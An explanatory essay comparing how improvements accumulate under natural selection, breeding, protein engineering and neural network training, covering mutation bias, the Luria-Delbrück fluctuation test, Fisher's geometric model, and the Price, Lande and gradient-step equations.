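# Directed and undirected variation: how fast improvements accumulate in natural selection, breeding, engineering and machine-learning training

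## What directed variation means and how speed is compared

Organisms, crops, enzymes and neural networks all improve by accumulating changes, but those changes arise in different ways. Natural selection acts on mutations, which are changes in DNA that occur regardless of whether they would help the organism. Breeders choose which animals and plants reproduce, but mostly wait for the same kind of mutations. Engineers often choose both the changes and which ones to keep. Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The algorithms that train them calculate whether to raise or lower each parameter before changing it.

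People who work on engineered processes tend to assume that these are faster than natural selection. *Droplet Microfluidics and Directed Evolution of Enzymes*, a review of laboratory methods for improving proteins, calls directed evolution "generally faster and with better control than natural selection". *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces a broader version of the claim to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than living ones, partly because design would replace random variation. Is the claim true, and by what measure of speed? How much does a process gain from choosing the changes themselves, beyond what it gains from choosing which ones to keep? And when do gains build on one another?

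### Variation, selection and inheritance

On an island where the seeds are hard, some finches may have longer beaks than others. Biologists call such differences variation. Long-beaked birds crack more seeds and raise more chicks, which is selection. Chicks tend to have beaks like their parents', which is inheritance. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970. When all three hold, the make-up of a population changes over the generations.

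A bird's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave, relative to others in the population. The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the proportional advantage in fitness that a mutation gives its carrier: if short-beaked birds leave 100 surviving offspring for every 105 that the same number of long-beaked birds leave, *s* is 0.05. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses finch beaks to show what such an advantage does. If *p* is the share of long-beaked birds, the change in that share over one generation is

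$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p\,(1-p)}{1+s\,p}$$

When *s* is 0.05 and 1% of the birds have long beaks, their share rises by about 0.05 percentage points in a generation. At 50%, it rises by 1.2 points. The rise slows again once short-beaked birds become rare. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 190 generations, assuming chance plays no part.

Offspring usually inherit only part of what sets their parents apart. A bird may have a long beak because of its genes or because it ate well as a chick, and only the genetic part passes on. Heritability, written *h²*, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning those whose effects sum and so carry over from parent to offspring. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, works through an example using human height. If taller people have slightly more children, the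 average parent, counted once per child, might stand 0.2 standard deviations above the average of the whole generation. (The standard deviation measures how widely a trait spreads around its mean.) With a heritability of 0.5, the children's average would rise by half of that, 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly a centimetre. Gingerich does not claim that selection caused the real increase in height between the two generations in the example, which better nutrition could explain.

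Small gains matter because they accumulate, and a thought experiment that Richard Dawkins made famous gives a sense of how much. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and opens on one phrase. Someone who respins all the wheels every second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to open it, by Arthur's calculation. If each wheel instead locks in place once it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about ten minutes when the letters have to come right in a fixed order, and to about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, when they can come right in any order.

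The lock makes selection easier than it is in nature, since it has a known target and never loses a correct letter. Arthur says explicitly that natural selection has no such target. But the wheels spin at random in every version, so the whole reduction from 10²⁵ years to minutes comes from keeping the right letters, not from directed variation. Anyone who credits directed variation with the speed of a process therefore has to compare that process with undirected variation *plus* selection, not with pure guesswork.

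The fixed-order lock also illustrates epistasis, in which the effect of one change depends on which other changes are already present. A correct letter on the ninth wheel gives no benefit until the first eight are correct.

### Gradients and compounding

Training a neural network usually works without a population. There is one network, a formula called the loss that measures how wrong its answers are, and a rule for adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. The rule relies on the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter, that gives the change in performance when each parameter changes slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. If the loss rises with the first parameter at a slope of 3 and falls with the second at a slope of 1, a step of size 0.01 lowers the first parameter by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.01. In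 symbols, with θ for the parameters, η for the step size and L for the loss:

$$\theta \rightarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, places natural selection and gradient methods on one spectrum. At one end, the average of a population of alternatives changes as some become more common, while at the other, a single set of parameters moves according to slopes measured at its current values.

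Gains in any of these processes may compound, or build on earlier gains, in two ways. Gains can multiply, so two changes that each raise output by 10% together raise it by 21%. An improvement can also speed up the search for the next one, as when a better microscope helps a lab build better microscopes. Either can happen without the other, so evidence that gains multiply is not evidence that search is accelerating. Lo and Zhao's model, for instance, holds the effectiveness of learning and search fixed across generations. They suggest that this effectiveness might rise in AI systems that improve themselves, but their results do not depend on that.

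### Where direction enters

"Directed" can describe either variation or selection, and the two are easy to confuse. Variation is directed when changes are more likely to arise *because* they would improve the thing being changed, and undirected when their chance of arising does not depend on whether they would help. Selection is directed when a person or program chooses which candidates to keep, using a criterion it has set. Boudry and Friederich separate the two in *The Selfish Machine*, where they argue with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks about whether competition will make AI systems selfish. They point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where changes come from or who, if anyone, chooses among them.

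| Process | How new changes arise | What decides which changes stay |
|---|---|---|
| Wild evolution | Undirected mutation | Survival and reproduction; no one chooses |
| Ordinary breeding | Undirected mutation | The breeder, who picks the parents |
| Protein engineering | Anything from undirected mutation to deliberate design | The experimenter, through a laboratory test |
| Gradient-based training | Directed by the gradient | Usually every step stays; people choose among finished networks |
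| AI development by research teams | Partly directed, by the researchers' knowledge | Researchers and companies, through tests and sales |

Ordinary breeding directs selection but not mutation, and it is the case people most often misclassify. Arthur discusses the objection that a gradient biases the variation in network training, and offers selective breeding as a biological parallel in which artificial selection controls variation among the offspring. This is partly right, because a breeder who mates the offspring of two high-yielding cows decides which existing versions of genes can combine in the calf. But the breeder's wish for more milk doesn't make a new mutation for higher yield more likely.

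Protein engineering spans the table's middle column, and its standard term "directed evolution" can mislead. The term refers to a laboratory method in which an experimenter makes many variants of a protein, tests them, and starts the next round from the best. As *Evolutionary algorithms and synthetic biology for directed evolution* explains, the classical version generates variants at random, and the direction comes from the experimenter's choice among them, which makes it a form of breeding. Newer versions let the experimenter specify which building block goes at which position. *Predicting Drug Resistance Using Deep Mutational Scanning* describes an intermediate method, in which researchers pick a promising position in the protein and try every possible building block there because they cannot predict which will work.

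Gradient-based training has strongly directed variation but hardly any selection within a single run, because the algorithm does not normally produce competing candidates and discard the worse ones. This is due to the training method rather than to neural networks in general, since an evolution strategy can train the same kind of network by trying random changes to the parameters and moving towards those that scored better.

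Research teams are harder to classify as directed or undirected. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) observes that new ideas in the field do not look random in the way mutations do, but adds that random changes in genes do not produce purely random changes in organisms either. Boudry and Friederich place engineers somewhere between full foresight and none. Aircraft designers understand aerodynamics and can predict what many changes will do, but they still work partly by trial and error. How directed a team's variation is depends on how often its predictions come true, which can be measured.

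Charles Darwin made the essential point about breeding in *The Origin of Species* (1859): "Nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". He thought no one would have tried to make a fantail pigeon before seeing a bird with a slightly odd tail. Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a standard fixed in advance. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals and change the breed without meaning to. Two English flocks of Leicester sheep, both bred pure from the same stock for over fifty years, came to look like different varieties, although neither owner intended it. In natural selection, no person chooses which animals breed.

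In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domestication, Darwin describes unconscious selection as shading into methodical selection. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) treats natural, unconscious and methodical selection as parts of one continuum. The domestication of the cat falls near the natural end. According to *Artificial Selection, or Adaptation to Human Demands*, wildcats that tolerated people did well on the rodents and refuse around early farming settlements, long before anyone bred cats on purpose. All three kinds of selection affect which variants leave descendants. As for how variants arise, Darwin writes in the 1868 chapter that man "does not attempt to cause variability", and does so only by accident, through crossing breeds and exposing them to new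 conditions.

### Faster per what?

Speed is the gain divided by a quantity such as time, money or the number of variants tested, and the choice of quantity can change which process is faster. In an invented example, two teams want to raise the activity of an enzyme. The design team studies the enzyme's structure and builds 10 variants per round at $1,000 each. Each round takes four weeks and adds 20 points of activity. The screening team makes 10,000 random variants per round at 10 cents each. Each round takes one week and adds 8 points.

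| Gain in activity | Design team | Screening team | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per round | 20 | 8 | Design |
| Per week | 5 | 8 | Screening |
| Per candidate tested | 2 | 0.0008 | Design |
| Per $1,000 | 2 | 8 | Screening |

Which team is faster depends on the unit used to measure speed. The useful measure is improvement per unit of whatever is scarce, so a firm with a deadline should count weeks, and a lab that can test only a handful of proteins should count candidates.

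In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the fastest setting also depends on whether speed is counted in generations or in variants tested. An agent generates variants of its behaviour in each generation and keeps the best. Closing 99% of an initial shortfall in growth takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. Twenty variants per generation is therefore the fastest setting in generations but the slowest in variants tested, since it requires about 74, compared with about 6 for one variant per generation.

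The same model ranks such "agent-directed" evolution above the inheritance of learned behaviour, and that above natural selection, provided that learning is effective enough. Two of Lo and Zhao's assumptions weaken this result as support for directed variation. In their model, every variant the agent tries moves towards the optimum, with only the distance left to chance, and natural selection operates without mutation. The model shows what follows if a process can aim its changes well, but whether real processes can do so is an empirical question.

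For living things the usual denominator is the generation, because selection acts through births and deaths. The standard unit is the haldane, a change in a trait's mean of one standard deviation per generation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane discussed the ingredients in 1949, and Gingerich named the unit in 1993. To calculate a rate, one takes the logarithms of the measurements, subtracts the earlier mean from the later, and divides by the standard deviation and by the number of generations:

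$$H = \frac{\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1}{s_p \, I}$$

Here $s_p$ is the standard deviation pooled over both samples and $I$ is the interval in generations. In Gingerich's height example, the logged means are 5.140 and 5.145 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the change over one generation is 0.1 haldanes. Dividing by the standard deviation puts beaks and body weights on one scale and relates the change to the variation available to selection. An older unit, the darwin, is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years, and it takes no account of variation or generations.

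Converting between years and generations requires a generation time, which varies considerably between species. *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle* uses 7 years for cattle and 2 for sheep, so seven centuries of herding amount to 100 generations of cattle and 350 of sheep. If both species changed at the same rate in haldanes, the sheep would change three and a half times as much per year. Sometimes the generation time is unknown. *Life history change in response to fishing and an introduced predator*, a study of a small fish in East Africa, reports rates only in darwins because no one had estimated the generation time of the Ugandan populations and it had probably shifted during the period studied.

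The measured rate also depends on the length of the interval. A trait that rises by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation and falls by 0.1 in the next has changed at 0.1 haldanes over each generation, but at zero over the two together. Gingerich therefore argues that rates over different intervals are not directly comparable, so a few years of breeding cannot be set directly against a million years of fossils. *PROCEED v6.1* (Gorné, Hendry and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest current collection, which holds 9,263 rates of change from 428 species. The collection excludes artificial selection experiments by design, so a comparison with breeding needs figures from elsewhere.

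The haldane can't be used to compare biology with machine learning, because it requires a population with a spread of values and a training run usually has only one network. Comparisons of speed are more reliable within a field, where two methods can start from the same network or enzyme and work toward the same goal, and speed can be measured by the steps, tests or money each method uses.

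## Whether mutation is undirected, and how often it helps

Natural selection works on undirected variation only if helpful mutations are no more likely to arise *because* they would help. Biologists usually call such mutation random, which is misleading because some mutations are more likely than others. Merlin (2010) explains in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that geneticists have known since the first decades of mutation research that some genes mutate more than others, and some positions in DNA mutate at least ten times as often as the rest. Cytosine, one of the four chemical letters of DNA, is unstable, so stretches rich in it change more often. Ultraviolet light mostly alters stretches where another letter, thymine, repeats. Biologists call such differences mutation bias.

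Mutation can be biased without being directed. Ultraviolet light alters repeated thymines whether or not the organism would benefit, and mutations caused by heat do not tend to make organisms tolerate heat. Stress that raises the mutation rate across the whole genome is harder to classify, because more mutations arise when the organism needs them. Merlin still classes these as chance mutations, because the process does not specifically produce the useful ones. If one mutation in a hundred helps, a tenfold higher rate produces ten times as many of both the helpful mutations and the others.

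### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria. Some biologists thought the virus caused the resistance. Others thought a few resistant mutants had been there all along and the virus merely killed everything else. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to distinguish these explanations by comparing many similar cultures.

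If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant when the virus arrives. Similar cultures should then contain similar numbers of resistant cells, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to the mean.

If resistance instead arises by mutation while the culture is growing, the number of resistant cells depends heavily on when the mutation occurs. A mutation just before the end leaves one or two resistant cells, while one ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because the culture contains few cells at that stage, so most cultures should have few resistant cells or none, and an occasional culture should have a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player bets and very occasionally pays a jackpot.

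Luria, who did the experiments, started each culture with only 50 to 500 *Escherichia coli* bacteria, so that it was unlikely to contain a resistant cell from the outset. The cultures grew to full density without any virus. Luria then spread samples on plates already coated with virus and counted the colonies that survived. In one experiment with 87 cultures, the counts were:

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
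|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–5 | 12 |
| 6–10 | 5 |
| 11–50 | 13 |
| 51–200 | 7 |
| 201–500 | 4 |

The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431, about 225 times as large. As a control, Luria took ten samples from a single culture. Their mean was 16.7 and their variance 15, so the counting method did not cause the large variance.

The four cultures with more than 200 resistant cells are evidence against directed mutation. Every culture was exposed to the same virus in the same way, after growth had finished, so if the virus had caused the resistance, the cultures should have had similar numbers of resistant cells. The cultures with no resistant cells are equally strong evidence. If each cell had responded independently to the virus, with an average of 28.6 resistant cells per culture, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had none.

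The empty cultures also give the mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is *m*, the share of cultures with no mutation is $e^{-m}$. A third of the cultures had none, so *m* is 1.10. With about 240 million bacteria in each culture, that comes to roughly three resistance mutations per billion bacteria per division.

Other researchers later confirmed the result more directly. By testing the siblings of cells rather than the cells themselves, they bred pure cultures of drug-resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the drug. This shows that some mutations arise without regard to need, but not that all of them do. *Microfluidic Ecology Unravels the Genetic and Ecological Drivers of T4r Bacteriophage Resistance* reports that Holmes and colleagues reanalyzed the 1943 data and ruled out the theory that the virus caused all the resistance. A mixed theory,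 in which some mutations arose before exposure and some in response to it, fits the data as well as the theory that all of them arose before.

Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that bacteria have other defences against viruses, so a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret. One such defence, CRISPR, copies a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome, where it helps the bacterium and its descendants recognise the virus. This is directed, heritable change in nature, but it depends on specialised machinery that deals with one kind of threat.

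### Mutations that seemed to arise on demand

Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, argued that the fluctuation test could not have detected directed mutation even if it existed. The virus kills sensitive cells quickly, but a mutation to resistance takes effect only several generations after the DNA changes, so a bacterium that responded to the virus with the right mutation would still have died.

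Cairns and colleagues therefore studied starving cells. They took *E. coli* with a defective gene for digesting the sugar lactose and spread them on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells could not grow, but they stayed alive for days, and any cell whose gene mutated back to a working form could start a colony. The plates had about 20 colonies after two days and gained about eight a day after that. When the experimenters added the lactose one or three days late, the colonies were delayed by the same amount. The cells were apparently not accumulating repaired genes until lactose was present.

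Cairns and colleagues also tested whether the cells on lactose were mutating more in general. They looked for mutations that gave resistance to valine, an amino acid, because this resistance would not have helped cells on those plates. The number of valine-resistant cells did not rise. A stranger case involved bacteria that lacked the usual lactose gene but could activate a dormant one through two separate mutations. Each mutation arises in fewer than one cell in 100 million during growth, and neither helps without the other. Both should occur together by chance in fewer than one cell in 10¹⁶, yet cells with both mutations appeared on lactose plates within about two weeks.

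The paper suggested that a cell might make varied RNA copies of a gene and write the most successful one back into its DNA, but it acknowledged that "three or four rather ambiguous experiments" could not settle the question.

Later work, much of it on a strain with a different defect in the lactose gene, produced two main explanations, both described in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018). The first is that starvation raises the mutation rate across the whole genome, and only the cells that happen to repair the lactose gene grow into visible colonies. The second is that some cells already carry extra copies of the defective gene. The gene in that strain still works slightly, so cells with more copies can grow a little on lactose, and their descendants can gain more copies, each of which is another chance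 for a repair. This could also explain why useless mutations accumulated more slowly, since the cells would be making extra copies of the lactose gene but not of the others.

Lactose does not cause the mutation that the cell needs in either explanation. Cairns's own later work with Patricia Foster helped establish this, according to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*. I think the strong claim of 1988 has been refuted for the lactose system, although biologists still disagree about how much each explanation contributes.

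A more modest claim remained after the dispute, that stressed bacteria evolve faster because they mutate more. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer found that the usual measurements exaggerate how much stress raises the mutation rate. The standard method estimates the number of cell divisions from the final population size, which assumes that no cells die. If eight cells die for every ten divisions, it takes five divisions to add one cell, so the method undercounts the opportunities for mutation. After the researchers corrected for deaths, the estimated increase in mutation rate fell from 14-fold to 6-fold for the antibiotic norfloxacin and disappeared for kanamycin. Both drugs also reduced the genetic diversity that the bacteria produced, while hydrogen peroxide strongly increased it. Stress can therefore speed up the supply of variation, but a higher mutation rate does not guarantee a faster supply.

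### Whether useful places mutate more

Mutation could still be biased towards useful changes if it were more frequent in the parts of the genome where changes are more likely to help. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg (2019), in *What is mutation?*, make the case for this in bacteria. When starved *E. coli* repair a break in their DNA, they make errors most often within about a thousand letters of the break, and the error rate falls to near its usual level about 60,000 letters away. Breaks may be more common in genes the cell is using, and those genes are more likely to matter for coping with the stress. In another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, starvation causes more mutations in test genes when the cell reads those genes more often. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg say that more work is needed to establish whether bacteria have evolved to concentrate mutations where they help. Even if they have, this mechanism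 would increase harmful changes in an active gene as well as helpful ones.

Monroe and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported the opposite kind of bias, one that protects important genes. *Arabidopsis* is a small weed that plant geneticists use as a standard test species. The main data came from 107 lines of plants, each bred for 25 generations from randomly chosen parents so that selection had little chance to remove harmful mutations. Mutations were about half as frequent inside genes as in the surrounding DNA, and rarer still in essential genes. They linked this pattern to chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Theory gives reason to doubt that selection could fine-tune the mutation rate of a single gene, because the benefit would be too small to outweigh chance, but a mechanism that protects many genes at once avoids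 this problem.

The main objection is that sequencing errors alone could have created the reported pattern. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Is the Mutation Rate Lower in Genomic Regions of Stronger Selective Constraints?*, noted that Monroe's team had counted many more mutations than the known mutation rate of *Arabidopsis* would produce. The extra ones clustered in repetitive stretches of DNA, where sequencing machines often make mistakes. Liu and Zhang also found no similar protection in yeast or humans. Monroe's team has defended its finding. If the finding holds up, plants avoid some harmful mutations, which raises the helpful share of the remainder without making any helpful mutation more frequent.

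Adi Livnat's group at the University of Haifa has instead measured how often two mutations that are most useful in Africa arise in people. In 2022 it reported a search for new copies of the sickle-cell mutation, which protects carriers against malaria, in sperm from African and European donors. It found nine copies in the African samples, from at least three separate mutation events, and none in the European ones. In 2025 the group reported that an *APOL1* gene mutation that protects against the sleeping-sickness parasite also arises more often in African than in European donors.

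Livnat argues that such rates reflect information that genomes accumulated over many generations, rather than a response to immediate need. The results are intriguing but don't yet establish this. Three events is a small sample, and differences in the surrounding DNA could raise a mutation's rate regardless of whether it is useful. The group also chose both mutations because they were already known to be useful. A broader test would have to compare many useful and useless mutations of the same chemical type.

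### How often a mutation helps

The distribution of fitness effects describes what shares of mutations help, harm or do nothing, and how large those effects are. Sanjuán, Moya and Elena measured it in 2004 for vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They made single-letter changes at random places in the virus's genome and grew each mutant in competition with the original. About 40% of the changes were lethal and about 30% were harmful but not lethal. Just over a quarter had no detectable effect, and only a few per cent helped. The virus has a very compact genome with little room for harmless change.

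Newer methods can test hundreds of thousands of variants of a gene at once. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports that most single mutations in these experiments are neutral or slightly harmful and only a small fraction help. That fraction depends on the environment and on which other mutations the organism carries.

How often mutation helps also depends on mutation bias. Deepa Agashe's group altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* so that different types of mutation became common. Strains that produced more of the types rare in ordinary *E. coli* had a wider range of helpful mutations available, while strains with an exaggerated version of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. This is probably because the common mutations in ordinary *E. coli* have already produced most of the helpful changes they can,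 and selection has kept them. Bias can therefore affect the speed of evolution considerably without being directed, and a species' usual bias may even slow its adaptation.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher gave a geometric explanation of why random changes so often fail. He treated each of an organism's *n* traits as one dimension of a space, so that the organism is a point and the best combination of traits, the optimum, is another point at distance *z*. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

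With a single trait, the answer is simple. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, use a model of this kind, in which any change larger than 2*z* overshoots so far that it does harm, and half of the smaller changes help. With more traits, a mutation can also go wrong by moving sideways. If θ is the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, the square of the new distance is

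$$z^2 + r^2 - 2zr\cos\theta$$

This is smaller than $z^2$ only when $\cos\theta$ is greater than $r/2z$. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given line, and $\cos\theta$ is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that a mutation helps is therefore about

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

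where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

For an organism with 25 traits and a mutation whose size is 0.4 of the distance to the optimum, the expression in brackets is 1, and the mutation has about a 16% chance of helping. With 100 traits the expression is 2 and the chance falls to about 2%. With 400 traits the chance is about 0.003%. Smaller mutations are more likely to help, and the chance approaches 50% as their size approaches zero, but the gain from each one also shrinks toward zero. Mutations with very small gains are also easily lost by chance before they spread.

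A change aimed straight at the optimum, by contrast, helps whenever it is smaller than 2*z*, however many traits there are. In this model, the advantage of directed variation therefore grows with the number of traits that must be right at once, which is also why random search can be so inefficient in neural networks with billions of parameters. A random mutation also becomes less likely to help as the organism approaches its optimum, because *z* shrinks. This broadly matches a pattern Li and colleagues describe, in which the average effect of new mutations often becomes worse as the organism's fitness rises.

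Selection can change the mutation rate in response, but this doesn't make any single mutation more likely to help. Weinreich and colleagues note that gene versions that raise the rate often take over in asexual microbes placed in a new laboratory environment, where there is much to improve. In populations that are already well adapted, versions that lower the rate often take over instead.

### How past selection shapes new variation

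The model unrealistically assumes that mutations are equally likely to move an organism in any direction. Genes act through development, the growth of an egg or seed into an adult. A mutation that lengthens one leg usually lengthens the opposite leg too, so an animal does not need two matching mutations to keep walking straight. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. It can itself evolve, because lineages that readily produce successful offspring leave more descendants.

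Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, simulated the evolution of organisms made of a row of cells. Each organism had a network of genes that switched one another on and off, producing a pattern as the organism developed. Its fitness depended on how closely the pattern matched a target, which alternated between two forms. Mutations to the network were random throughout. The researchers tried 105 pairs of targets and examined 15 in detail. For some pairs, the populations evolved networks in which a few mutations could turn one target pattern into the other, so random changes to the genes had come to produce useful changes in form.

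This did not happen in other pairs of targets. Some populations evolved a single network that could develop into either pattern, depending on the starting state of its cells, so they needed no mutation to switch. Other populations did badly. In one pair, adapting to the first target left the population where almost no mutation changed how well it matched the second, and progress from there was harder than from a random starting point. Alternating targets raised average fitness overall, but the best fitness reached went up in some pairs and down in others.

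Living bacteria can evolve a similar bias. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two forms by mutation, and replaced failed lineages with copies of successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of repeated DNA that mutated about 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations switched the bacteria between the two forms. This is about as close as undirected mutation and selection have come to directed mutation in the laboratory. But the stretch also mutates when the bacteria already have the right form, and its high mutation rate helps only because the bacteria keep needing the same two forms.

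These results make mutation less different from directed variation when new problems resemble old ones. Suppose that development confines the mutations in the 100-trait example to 25 workable dimensions that contain the optimum. By Fisher's formula, the chance that a mutation of the same size helps then rises from about 2% to about 16%. Within those 25 dimensions, a mutation is still as likely to point away from the optimum as towards it, whereas a gradient gives the direction of improvement for the current task at every step. If a new environment favours a form outside the 25 dimensions, the same bias makes that form harder to reach.

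## The equation that breeding, natural selection and gradient descent share

Mutations arise without regard to what would help, yet selection still moves a population's average traits towards higher fitness. The equation biologists use for that movement has nearly the same form as the rule for training a neural network. The two processes differ mostly in what determines the size and direction of each step.

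### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, working in London, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Write *z* for a trait such as beak length and *w* for fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The change in the average trait is

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It is positive if long-beaked birds leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

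Suppose a population of finches has equal numbers of birds with three beak lengths (the figures are invented):

| Parent's beak (mm) | Fitness | Chicks' average beak (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

The parents average 11 mm. Multiplying each group's deviation in beak length by its deviation in fitness, and averaging the results, gives a covariance of (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or 0.133 mm. The average beak length would increase by that much if chicks matched their parents exactly. But beak length in this example has a heritability of 0.5, so the chicks of extreme parents are closer to the average than their parents are. The second term is therefore −0.067 mm, and the chicks average 11.067 mm.

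*The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) explains that the total change is exactly the sum of the two parts. This is true because the equation only rearranges the definition of an average. The same change can also be split in other ways. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses a version that moves the effect of heritability into the first term and leaves the second as the average difference between parents and offspring, not weighted by fitness. For the finches, the first term is then 0.067 mm and the second is zero.

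This second version shows more clearly where directed variation would enter. Mutations that are as likely to shorten a beak as to lengthen it add nothing to the second term, the plain average difference. They help only by supplying the variation that selection acts on. If mutations tended to lengthen beaks whenever long beaks were useful, the second term would be positive, and the population would improve even if every bird left the same number of chicks.

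### Lande's equation and the gradient step

The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Among the finches, fitness rises by 0.2 for each extra millimetre of beak and the variance in beak length is 0.667, which gives 0.133 again. Only half of that variance is genetic and passes to the chicks, so the average beak length rises by 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067 mm. For a single trait, this calculation is the breeder's equation, which breeders use to predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection.

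In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande wrote the same relationship for many traits at once:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta$$

Here β is a list of slopes, one per trait. Each slope is the rate at which the logarithm of fitness rises as that trait increases slightly and the others stay the same, so a slope of 0.1 means roughly 10% more offspring per unit of the trait. *G* is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The variances measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and the covariances measure how much the same genes affect both traits in a pair, so selection on one also changes the other.

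The gradient step in training has a similar form:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\nabla U$$

*U* is performance (the loss with its sign reversed), and η is the step size. Both equations multiply a list of slopes by a term that sets how far to move. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent".

The multipliers can make a large difference, however. Suppose that two traits are equally worth improving, with β = (0.1, 0.1), and that their genetic variances are 1 and 0.01 with no covariance. Selection moves the population by

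$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.001\end{pmatrix}$$

A gradient step with η = 1 moves both traits by 0.1. If nothing else changed, selection would need 100 generations to move the second trait that far. If the trait had no variance, selection would never move it, however useful the change, because selection can only make existing variants more or less common.

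Some of this contrast depends on the choice of units. If a biologist measured the second trait in units a tenth as large, its variance would be 1 and its slope 0.01. A gradient step in the new units would be (0.1, 0.01), which is (0.1, 0.001) in the old ones, the same change that selection produces. Selection changes the population in the same way whatever the units, but a plain gradient step depends on how the programmer scaled the parameters. Changing the units still can't make selection work on a trait with no variation.

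Grimmer shows why variation is needed by following the descendants of a single asexual organism. In the first generation the average doesn't move, because there are no differences to select among. Mutation then adds a variance of μ² per generation, so in successive generations the average moves by μ², 2μ² and 3μ² times the slope. It keeps speeding up until the descendants are too spread out for a single slope to describe them all. Strong selection slows the change because, as Frank notes, it uses up variation in the direction it favours, and mutation may take a long time to restore it.

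### Frank's general form

Frank's 2025 paper extends the comparison to most of the algorithms that people use to train neural networks. Its general form is

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Frank calls *f* the force, *M* the metric, *b* the bias and ξ the noise. The table shows what each one means in natural selection, plain gradient descent and Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

| Term | Natural selection | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
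|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | Slope of fitness on each trait | Gradient of performance | Gradient of performance |
| *M* | Variances and covariances of the traits | One step size for all parameters | A separate step size for each parameter |
| *b* | Average change from parent to offspring, for example through biased mutation | None | Momentum from earlier steps |
| ξ | Chance | None if each step uses all the data | Error from using a random sample of the data |

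Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient squared. It divides the first average by the square root of the second. If one parameter's gradient stays at 10 and another's stays at 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 100 times as far, whereas Adam moves both by about the same amount. The first average also gives Adam momentum, so a parameter keeps moving for a while after its gradient falls to zero.

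To get from a population to a single network, Frank imagines the population becoming increasingly concentrated around its average. The slope of fitness across the population then approaches the gradient at one point. But the variances also shrink towards zero, which would stop all movement, so Frank replaces them with a metric from another source. The available variation determines *M* in a population, whereas in training the programmer chooses *M* or has the algorithm calculate it.

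When the Price equation is applied literally to a single network with no competitors, the covariance is zero because nothing varies. The whole gradient step falls into the second term, where directed variation belongs. Selection and training share a formula, but selection changes which variants are common, while training changes the network itself.

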